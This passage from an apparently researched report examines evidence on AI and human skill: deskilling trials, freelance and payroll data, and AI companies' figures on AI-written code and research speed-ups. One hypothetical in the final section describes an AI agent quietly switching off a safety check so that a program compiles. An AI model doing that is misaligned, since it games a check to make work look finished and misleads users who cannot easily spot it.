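The seniors may also have gained something narrower than legal judgement. AI had written the faulty draft, and the lawyers with the tool had been working with AI-written text for three months, so they may have learned what sort of mistakes AI makes. That would still be useful. A test at the start would have shown how much each lawyer changed. In the plan for the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lawyers were to correct drafts in both rounds, but they did so only in the second.

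Lichtenberg reports that Google made the tool, paid for the study and employed six of the seven authors. But patent attorneys from an independent firm marked the work without knowing who had used AI, which leaves less room for bias.

### Gains that disappear with the tool

The patent lawyers were doing their own job. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked management consultants to do data science, which the consulting firm BCG would normally give to a specialist. Most had never written code. One randomly chosen group had ChatGPT and some training in it. The other had training in public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant had two 90-minute tasks, designed so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone.

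The consultants who used ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction than those who worked without it. ChatGPT users who already knew a little coding did as well on the coding and statistics tasks as professional data scientists working without AI. When everyone later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it did no better than the others.

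They did no worse either. Developers who learned Trio by hand came away knowing more than those with AI, but the researchers found no such difference for consultants who had searched for their own answers. So the trial is good evidence that people can produce specialist work without becoming specialists, but only weak evidence that AI kept them from learning. Three hours of practice may be too little to learn much data science by any method. Many consultants also dropped out. Wiles and colleagues give the sample as 573, but 986 enrolled and only 487 submitted work on the tasks.

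Riva and colleagues describe a similar result among 117 university students. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but gained no more knowledge than students with other kinds of support. Among the consultants, those who had used ChatGPT were worse than the others at predicting which problems it could solve after the experiment ended, and tended to overrate it.

The consultants resemble the people Huang, Jin and Li expect to do well with AI. They all had degrees and were used to unfamiliar problems, and with ChatGPT they could do work in a new field within an afternoon. But afterward they had no more expertise in that field than people who had worked without ChatGPT. If the advantage in some line of work does shift to people like them, they will have it only while they have the tool.

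In creative work, too, performance can return to where it was. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students spend part of every day for a week thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects and new features for products. About half used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and had better ideas on those days. On the seventh day, without it, they did about as well as the students who had worked alone throughout, and the same was broadly true a month later. In the few cases where the paper's tables show a significant difference on either occasion, the former ChatGPT users did better.

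The ideas of students who had used ChatGPT were still more alike a month later. Their average similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.33 among students who hadn't used it, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. That could be a lasting change that isn't reflected in quality scores, though the evidence comes from one short task and a small group. Because the participants were students doing exercises, we can't tell from the experiment whether a practised novelist or songwriter would lose any craft after years of working with AI.

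### Experts who rely on the tool

Evidence that AI erodes a skill has to come from people who were good at it before AI arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 skilled endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that each had done more than 2,000 examinations. After the AI was introduced, examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist.

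Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of the fall, but its true size could be trivial or very serious.

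The study is weaker than its random assignment suggests, because the fall comes from comparing patients before the centres introduced AI with patients afterwards, and the assignment did not make those two groups similar. It only made patients examined with AI similar to those examined without it after the introduction. The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. Fewer people with adenomas may have come in during the second period, or the doctors may have been busier. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before, but other differences may have mattered too. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

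Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors' skills may not have atrophied, because they never stopped practising. They did 648 examinations without AI in those three months, about 34 each, on top of many thousands in earlier years. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to a system that would catch what they missed, and looked less carefully when it was off. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes a similar suggestion from the study, that doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI.

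When a doctor misses an adenoma, the hospital should care whether the doctor lacked skill or attention, because the remedies differ. Showing doctors their own detection rates might fix a lack of attention within weeks, but doctors who lack skill would need to retrain. Following the same doctors for some months after switching the AI off for good would help to show which problem they have, as with the two experts in the invented example.

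Yuichi Mori, who worked on the study, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that AI still finds more cancers overall. A hospital could therefore detect more disease than before while its doctors detect less on their own, and it would notice the decline in their skill only when the system failed or someone had to overrule it. The AI in the study only flagged polyps and was not generative, so a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis may react differently.

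A group of accountants is a clearer case of atrophy, though the software they used was not AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, of accountants who lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade. They had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the endoscopists, they had gone years without practice, so they would be expected to forget. But the study had no comparison group, and some of the accountants will have joined after the system was introduced and never done those tasks by hand.

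The accountants' case also connects a fall in the price of a skill to its loss. Once the system did the routine tasks, nobody had a reason to pay accountants for the ability to do them, and the accountants gradually lost that ability. This may have harmed them very little while the system worked, and it became a problem only when the system went away.

### Juniors, seniors and people outside their field

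The evidence is strong in different respects for each group.

| | Result without AI | Kind of loss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors and students | Developers learned less, undergraduates learned more, junior lawyers showed no difference | Never-skilling, in some cases | Randomised, but mostly about a single sitting, and with few junior lawyers |
| Seniors | Lawyers improved, endoscopists found fewer adenomas, accountants had forgotten routine tasks | Possible atrophy, clearest for the accountants | Randomised for the improvement, observational for the losses |
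| People outside their field | Consultants knew no more than those without AI | No loss, because they had no skill in the field to lose | Randomised and fairly large, but with a few hours of practice and many dropouts |

The trials with juniors can show that AI caused the difference in learning, but not that the difference lasts. A developer who learns less about a library while using AI can still learn it later, when something breaks. Whether developers like this are worse engineers after five years depends on how often they get another chance to learn, and on whether fixing the problem is also left to the AI. The studies that found losses among seniors followed people doing real work over a longer period, but they can't rule out other causes, and the only randomised trial of seniors found a gain.

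What people still did themselves while using the tool may explain these results better than their seniority does. The senior lawyers had to judge every suggestion, so they practised something close to what the final test required. The accountants had stopped doing their routine tasks. Among learners, the undergraduates used the time to read, while many of the developers let the assistant deal with errors. If this explanation is right, AI preserves or builds a skill when working with it exercises that skill, and otherwise lets the skill decay. This fits most of the cases, but other explanations would too. Of these studies, only the high-school maths experiment randomly assigned people to tools that left them different amounts of the thinking to do.

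If that is right, the newer tools are more worrying than the ones in these trials. A developer in the Trio experiment could ask the assistant to explain a concept and then write the code themselves. Someone who gives the whole feature to an AI agent and checks that it runs has fewer occasions to ask for an explanation. Seniors can make up for this, at least for a while, with years of earlier practice that juniors don't have.

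All of these studies also begin with people who already had a job or a place on a course, so they can't measure what someone fails to learn when a firm uses AI for entry-level work instead of hiring them.

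## Evidence from hiring, pay and job tasks

Hiring and pay records can show whether firms are hiring fewer beginners and whether clients and employers value expertise less than before, but they do not measure skill.

### Freelancers on Upwork

Upwork is a website where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as translating a document or building an online shop. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 of its freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They examined whether clients' choices depended less on human capital after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

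The researchers divided what a client can see on a freelancer's profile into four groups: self-presentation (how freelancers describe themselves and their skills), credentials (education, previous jobs and portfolio), reputation (ratings, feedback and badges from earlier Upwork contracts) and hourly rate. They used software to turn the text in each of the first three groups into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the text's meaning. They therefore didn't have to decide in advance which degrees or skills matter, but nobody can tell what any single number stands for.

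For each quarter, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each freelancer's demand from the four groups. They then split each prediction between the groups using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In an invented example with only two groups, the average prediction is 0.60. Adding a translator's reputation raises it to 0.80, adding only her hourly rate raises it to 0.70, and adding both raises it to 0.84. Reputation contributes 0.20 if it is added first and 0.14 if it is added after the rate, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.17. The rate's Shapley value is 0.07, and the two values add up to the total increase of 0.24. With four groups, the researchers had to fit 16 models, one for every combination.

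Finally, they compared how these contributions changed in work more exposed to AI and in work less exposed. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that people could do in at most half the time with a language model, without lowering quality. If reputation's contribution fell by 5 points in translation and by 2 in photography, they would attribute the extra 3 points to AI. This assumes that the two would have changed in parallel without AI, as the three human-capital groups roughly had before ChatGPT.

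| Change after ChatGPT in the most exposed work, compared with unexposed work | Whole period | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for freelancers | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Contribution of credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Contribution of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three human-capital groups | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

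Siddiq and Zhang call these contributions "importance", but the contributions can fall even if clients care about quality as much as before. A profile also shows what kind of work someone does. If clients need fewer translators, the title "legal translator", a degree in languages and a history of translation contracts will all predict less demand than before, even if clients still choose the best translator they can find. The three contributions would then fall by about as much as demand, and they did. Siddiq and Zhang accept that the combined fall follows mechanically from the fall in demand. The rise in price's contribution is more informative, because a fall in demand wouldn't obviously cause it.

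In a more direct test, they split freelancers into a stronger and a weaker half by their human capital before ChatGPT. The gap in demand between the halves narrowed by an extra 6.2% in the most exposed work, and by 10.3% in the final year. The gap between expensive and cheap freelancers also narrowed, by 3.2% over the whole period (too imprecise to distinguish from zero) and by 7.9% in the final year. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, this gap should have grown. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes the 7.9% as an increase in contracts won by cheaper freelancers, but the gap could also have narrowed because expensive freelancers lost work that nobody else got.

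Some of the narrowing may come from the study's measure of demand, the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. If a strong freelancer goes from ten contracts to five and a weak one from two to one, both lose half their work. But the measure falls by 0.61 for the strong freelancer and 0.41 for the weak one, so the gap narrows by 0.20. A fall in demand that cut everyone's contracts by the same percentage would therefore look partly like a loss of value for human capital.

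The researchers also randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 kinds of work 2,000 times. The gap between stronger and weaker freelancers changed at least as much as it did in the real data in 35% of shuffles, or 17% for the final year. Both gaps narrowed as much as in the real data in only 4.4% of shuffles, or 0.5% for the final year, so the combined pattern is harder to explain by chance than either result alone.

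The exposure scores also look dated. Translation scores 0.80 and creative writing 0.67, but software development scores 0.05 and graphic design 0. AI agents now write much software and image generators can make logos, so the comparison group includes work that AI has changed, which probably makes the estimates too small.

The study counts contracts, not pay, and it measures signs of skill rather than skill itself. Clients may trust a polished profile less because AI can write one, but still want a good translator as much as before. That explanation fits reputation less well, because reputation comes from past clients. The study is suggestive evidence of a modest fall in the value of expertise in this market.

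### What happened to education

If AI raises the value of general human capital, as Huang, Jin and Li claim, clients should care more about education than before. The Upwork study can't show whether they do, because Siddiq and Zhang grouped education with previous jobs and portfolios as credentials and never estimated it separately. A larger fall in the value of work history could therefore hide a rise in the value of a degree. A separate test would need to use only the text about education and compare freelancers who do the same kind of work, because otherwise a degree in languages might only indicate that someone is a translator.

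An experiment by Cruces and colleagues provides more direct evidence on education, and it counts against the claim. According to Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the researchers gave the same business problem to adults with and without education beyond high school. AI closed about 75% of the productivity gap between the two groups, which made education less valuable on that task.

The hiring records contain no reasoning tests, so they can't show whether employers pay more for general ability. Anthropic's hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment, but that is one unusual company. So far, market data offer weak evidence that expertise is worth less and almost no evidence that general ability is worth more.

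### Who can enter an occupation

Autor and Thompson argue that pay for expertise also depends on how many other people could do the job. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) estimates how far AI could increase that number. For example, a nurse practitioner with AI guidance might carry out parts of a diagnosis that used to need a physician.

Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate the expertise required for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. The language models also judged which tasks AI could take over and how much expertise the others would need if the worker had an AI assistant. Hosseini and Lichtinger used the old and new requirements to calculate the increase in the share of workers who would qualify for each occupation, which they call the potential supply shift. If AI lowers a requirement from a level that 20% of workers meet to one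 that 35% meet, the shift is 15 percentage points. A second measure, the potential productivity gain, estimates how much time AI saves. In their economic model, the supply shift lowers an occupation's wage and the productivity gain raises it.

Productivity gains from AI rise with an occupation's level of expertise almost all the way to the top. The increase in workers able to enter an occupation also rises with expertise at first, but it drops sharply in the most expert occupations because few workers are close to qualifying for them. If AI makes surgery somewhat easier to learn, the share of people who could do it might go from 1% to 2%. The top occupations therefore become more productive with little new competition, while those in the upper middle see large increases in both productivity and competition. Low-paid occupations gain slightly because some of their workers leave for better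 jobs. Overall, wage inequality between occupations rises.

Althoff and Reichardt projected the opposite, a smaller gap between high and low wages. Both projections depend on language models' estimates of how AI changes tasks, and Hosseini and Lichtinger say such estimates are hard to validate. The projections also leave out new tasks and the speed at which firms adopt AI.

A second version of their model replaces the single scale of expertise with the time needed to retrain from each occupation to every other, so that a nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer. This version includes only the effect of easier entry. Inequality between occupations falls by about 9% in the long run, with about 80% of the fall coming within nine years. An expert could therefore have several years of normal pay before the new competition has its full effect.

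Klein Teeselink and Carey, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise of an occupation's tasks, but not where it lowered it. This fits Autor and Thompson's theory better than it fits the idea of a general fall in the price of expertise. However, advertised wages apply to new hires and may not match what existing staff earn.

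### The skilled tasks that people bring to Claude

Anthropic's calculation that AI would leave many jobs with less skilled tasks depends on estimates of how much schooling each task needs. No official source lists this, so Anthropic trained a model to predict it from the wording of the task, using the typical education in each occupation. The prediction for a task can be far above the typical schooling in its occupation. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but the model's prediction is 17.7 years for searching for laws relevant to a case, which resembles lawyers' work.

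The average task in the US economy requires 13.2 years of education, and the average task that people bring to Claude requires 14.4. Removing the tasks people bring to Claude would therefore lower the average for the work that remains. Technical writers, for example, would no longer analyse developments in a field to see what needs revising (18.7 years) or review published material (16.4), but they would still sketch illustrations (13.6) and observe production (13.5).

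But people may still have to do a covered task themselves. Anthropic counts a task as covered once it reaches a threshold of only 15 Claude conversations. A teacher who asks Claude about a lecture may still spend just as long giving it. The table uses the four tasks above and assumes, for illustration, that a technical writer used to spend ten hours a week on each.

| Invented example | Average schooling needed, weighted by hours |
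|---|---|
| Before AI | 15.6 years |
| AI does both covered tasks entirely | 13.6 years |
| AI halves the time the writer spends on each covered task | 14.9 years |
| The same, and the writer spends the saved time analysing developments | 15.8 years |

The same coverage could thus make the job less or more skilled. Claude also did somewhat worse on harder tasks, succeeding at 66% of college-level tasks on its website and 70% of tasks that need less than a high-school education. Anthropic notes that this could make experts more valuable for understanding and assessing the AI's work. These figures date from November 2025, and newer models fail less often.

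Later data suggest that people are still involved in the more valuable tasks, at least in chat. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared tasks from the best-paid and worst-paid thirds of occupations. In conversations about the better-paid work, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic sees this as closer to augmentation than replacement. But while people who had Claude produce a blog post in chat typically went through 13 rounds of messages, those who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically wrote one prompt.

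Years of schooling are also an imperfect measure of expertise. By Anthropic's measure, connecting wires to a circuit breaker needs little schooling, but most people shouldn't try it without an electrician's training. The tasks covered also keep changing. By March, Anthropic found that the average conversation on its website involved slightly lower-paid work than in earlier reports. The calculation describes what people used Claude for in one period. Showing that jobs had lost their skilled tasks would require records of how workers spend their time.

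### The dispute over entry-level jobs

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP to track employment by age and exposure to AI. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

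The 19% is the fall in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. After November 2022, their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, hardly changed, so these data show little devaluation in the form of lower wages.

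The main rival explanation is higher interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, point out in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The US central bank raised its interest rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (Axios, 2026) explains that newer workers usually suffer most in a downturn, because firms stop hiring and fewer people leave jobs that a beginner could fill.

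Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so Swedish data can help separate the effects of the two on hiring. An analysis in ProMarket of every vacancy on the Swedish public employment service's website found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall in job advertisements.

ChatGPT can't have started a decline that began before its release, but AI could still have deepened it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. It remains when they account for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They add that young workers in exposed jobs had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall wasn't just the end of a hiring boom. Interest rates alone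 don't readily explain why the gap is concentrated where AI automates work. Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still consider the question open. The gap shrinks when they account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a weaker market for young graduates in general. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. To separate the effect of AI from firms' other troubles, they compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month. In February, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that, by this method, the decline started later and reached about 16% by October 2025. The August version uses improved data, and its results still point in the same direction but depend more on the exact method.

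Lichtinger reports that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already cutting costs may be more likely both to adopt it and to cut junior jobs.

The most recent evidence on unemployment looks less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a US government household survey to study unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. It didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed.

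These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll data. A graduate who can't get a first job in software and becomes a shop manager doesn't add to unemployment, but there is one fewer young person in an exposed occupation. In a review, Brookings calls the evidence on AI and employment inconclusive and warns that companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The evidence on the cause is still inconclusive, but the gap among young workers has grown for another year, so an explanation based only on the interest-rate rises of 2022 and 2023 is less convincing than it was at first.

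### How fewer beginners become fewer experts

The supply of expertise depends less on why firms stopped hiring beginners than on how long they go without them. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, of whom 5% retire each year. Firms hire 100 beginners a year, and half of them become experts after ten years, so 50 new experts replace the 50 who retire. If firms then cut hiring to 80 beginners a year, the number of experts doesn't change for ten years, because people hired earlier are still finishing their training. After that, only 40 people become experts each year. After another ten years there are about 920 experts, and the number eventually settles at 800.

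The missing experts in this example never got the job that would have taught them, so no one has lost any skill. This is a form of never-skilling that happens outside the workplace. The would-be programmer who became a shop manager may be earning a good living and learning a lot without learning about programming.

The knowledge at risk may be the kind that AI is slowest to replace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from working with someone more experienced. If employers want more people with tacit knowledge but offer fewer of the jobs where people learn it, they will eventually have to compete for a shrinking group of workers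 who have it.

Several things could prevent this. In the example, firms could keep 1,000 experts with 80 beginners a year if 50 of them became experts instead of 40, perhaps because firms chose them more carefully or AI helped them learn. Experts could also retire later. If hiring recovered within two or three years, the profession would have only a small gap in one age group. Fewer experts may also be enough if AI takes over more of their work. But firms have to decide how many beginners to train about ten years before they know how many experts they will need.

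## Software developers and the staff of AI companies

Beginners who do find a first job in software may still learn less than their predecessors did, because AI now writes much of the code they would once have learned from writing. Staff at AI companies were among the first to hand over their coding to AI, so their experience is early, though atypical, evidence of which skills people stop practising.

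### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Respondents mostly handed over tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to check, and kept high-level design for themselves.

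The transcripts suggest that this boundary was already moving. Between February and August 2025, Claude's longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from an average of 10 actions to 21, while the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Design and planning grew from 1% of Claude Code use to 10%.

Many staff welcomed the chance to work outside their speciality. Engineers who normally build the parts of a program that users never see described making user interfaces, and researchers made their own data visualisations. Others worried about the skills they no longer practised. One engineer said that tracking down a hard bug by hand means reading a lot of code irrelevant to the bug, which is how people learn how the whole system works. Another said they were definitely losing skill as a software engineer but no longer needed it.

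Heavy use of Claude may erode the coding skills needed to check its code, a risk Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of mistake that takes experience to recognise. Some staff did a few tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

A senior engineer said it was sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, though the engineer also said the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Another employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. But about half reported no change in how their team worked together, and Anthropic didn't count questions, so the drop is some employees' impression. A drop could matter even if Claude's answers are good, because senior colleagues learn from juniors' questions what the juniors don't yet understand, and might notice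 when a junior is asking the wrong question.

The study can't show whether anyone lost skill, because nobody took a coding test without Claude. Engineers' own impressions may mislead, since someone who feels rusty may recover in a week and someone who feels sharp may not have coded without Claude recently. The answers about productivity are also weak evidence. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asks for people's names and has them recall their use of AI a year earlier in bands 20 percentage points wide. About half of the respondents had answered an open invitation, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. The questionnaire recorded years of experience, but Anthropic's published account doesn't compare juniors with seniors.

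### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that Google's share rose to 75% from about 25% in October 2024. OpenAI has published figures on how much its staff use its coding agent, Codex. The figures for Meta and Microsoft below are second-hand, from AIxploria's *75% of Google's New Code Is Now AI-Generated*.

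| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% (May 2026) | Lines merged into production code that the company can trace to Claude |
| Google | About 75% (2026) | New code that AI generates and engineers then review |
| OpenAI | 99.8% (June 2026) | Codex's share of all the text that AI tools produce inside the company |
| Meta | Over 75% (target for mid-2026) | Code that selected teams write with AI tools |
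| Microsoft | 20% to 30% (April 2025) | Code that AI generates |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies because they measure different things at different times. Meta's figure is a target, and OpenAI's isn't a share of code. All five companies are American, so the table doesn't show how much code AI writes at Chinese laboratories.

Even within one company, the share of code written by AI depends on what one counts. Suppose AI writes 800 of the 1,000 lines of code a team merges, plus 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI then wrote 80% of the merged code but 90% of all the code. Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objects to an even looser count, which would include any code that AI helped with.

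The amount of code people still write by hand matters more for their skills than AI's share of the total, and a high share alone doesn't establish that this amount has fallen. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people wrote 20% of that, each engineer would be writing about 1.6 times as much by hand as before. The real amount is probably far lower, because the lines not traced to Claude include automatically generated code and some that Claude wrote but the company's system missed.

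Better evidence comes from individuals. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months, and that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, had made a similar statement a few weeks earlier. By May, an unnamed Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing code. These people volunteered the information, and colleagues who still write code by hand have less reason to announce it.

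AI also does part of the code review. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it is merged. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. OpenAI says Codex was already reviewing every internal change in December 2025. People review code too, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

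Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, developers produced more code, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Total software output therefore rose less than coding productivity. The extra reviewing could help developers' skills by giving them some practice in explaining what is wrong with code.

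### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's evidence on research is more detailed than its evidence on code. The company tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

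In a second test, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how far each group closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

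To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So models can catch some of a researcher's worst decisions without having better judgement overall. Together, these tests suggest that AI is taking over running experiments faster than choosing what to study.

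An outside assessment supports Anthropic's view that this speeds up its research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

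### Why it is hard to measure how much AI helps developers

In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Developers have misjudged AI's effect on their work before. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

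That result is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. With AI, ten developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time, and 47 new recruits in 4% less. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. METR thinks both probably understate the benefit, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

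Holding back tasks can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 10%, when the true average is 38%.

A loss of skill could distort the result in the other direction. Suppose a task takes ten hours with or without AI. A year later it still takes ten hours with AI, but twelve without, because the developer is out of practice. A trial would then show AI cutting the time by 17%, although the developer is no faster than before. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which may only mean that unaided work had become more annoying. A trial of this kind can't show whether the tool has improved or the developer has lost skill. To find out, researchers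 would need to track developers' unaided speed on comparable tasks over time.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey that asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as their speed (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ when people use AI for work that was never worth doing by hand. Anthropic's staff said in August 2025 that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, which is roughly 16% of all their work. Some of this extra work, such as an optional data dashboard, may be worth little.

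METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value in the survey, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed in 2025. In another analysis, METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that the tasks they used Claude Code for would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

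METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of participants choosing their own tasks by asking all of them to speed up the same model-training program. Participants randomly assigned the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures the improvement between the two models but not how much the people contributed.

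### A wider range of work without wider knowledge

The engineers at Anthropic who described working outside their speciality relied only on their own impressions. Quispe and Xu studied what developers produced on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They identified the programming languages in 57 million changed files and compared people who had started using Claude Code with people who would start later.

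In the month they started, developers used 1.2 more languages that they had no record of using before than the comparison group did. The total number of languages they worked in initially rose by 2.5, but this increase shrank to 1.2 after one month and 0.7 after two, and continued towards zero later in the first year. Many of these developers seem to have used a new language for a project and then stopped using it.

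Some of the evidence suggests that developers are learning. When Quispe and Xu removed every change that listed Claude as co-author, about two-thirds of the initial increase remained. People may have been editing the agent's code themselves and learning the language as they did. But developers can delete the co-author label, the use of other AI tools may not be recorded, and changing one line in a file counts as working in its language.

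A programmer can use AI to deliver a program in a language they don't know. A Python programmer, for example, can ask an AI agent for a small web service in Rust, run it and see that it returns the right pages. Someone who knows Rust could also say which part is likely to fail under heavy use, or notice that the agent has switched off a safety check to make the program compile. The programmer's GitHub record would not show whether they had that knowledge. Similarly, the developers who learned a Python library with AI finished their task but did worse on the quiz.

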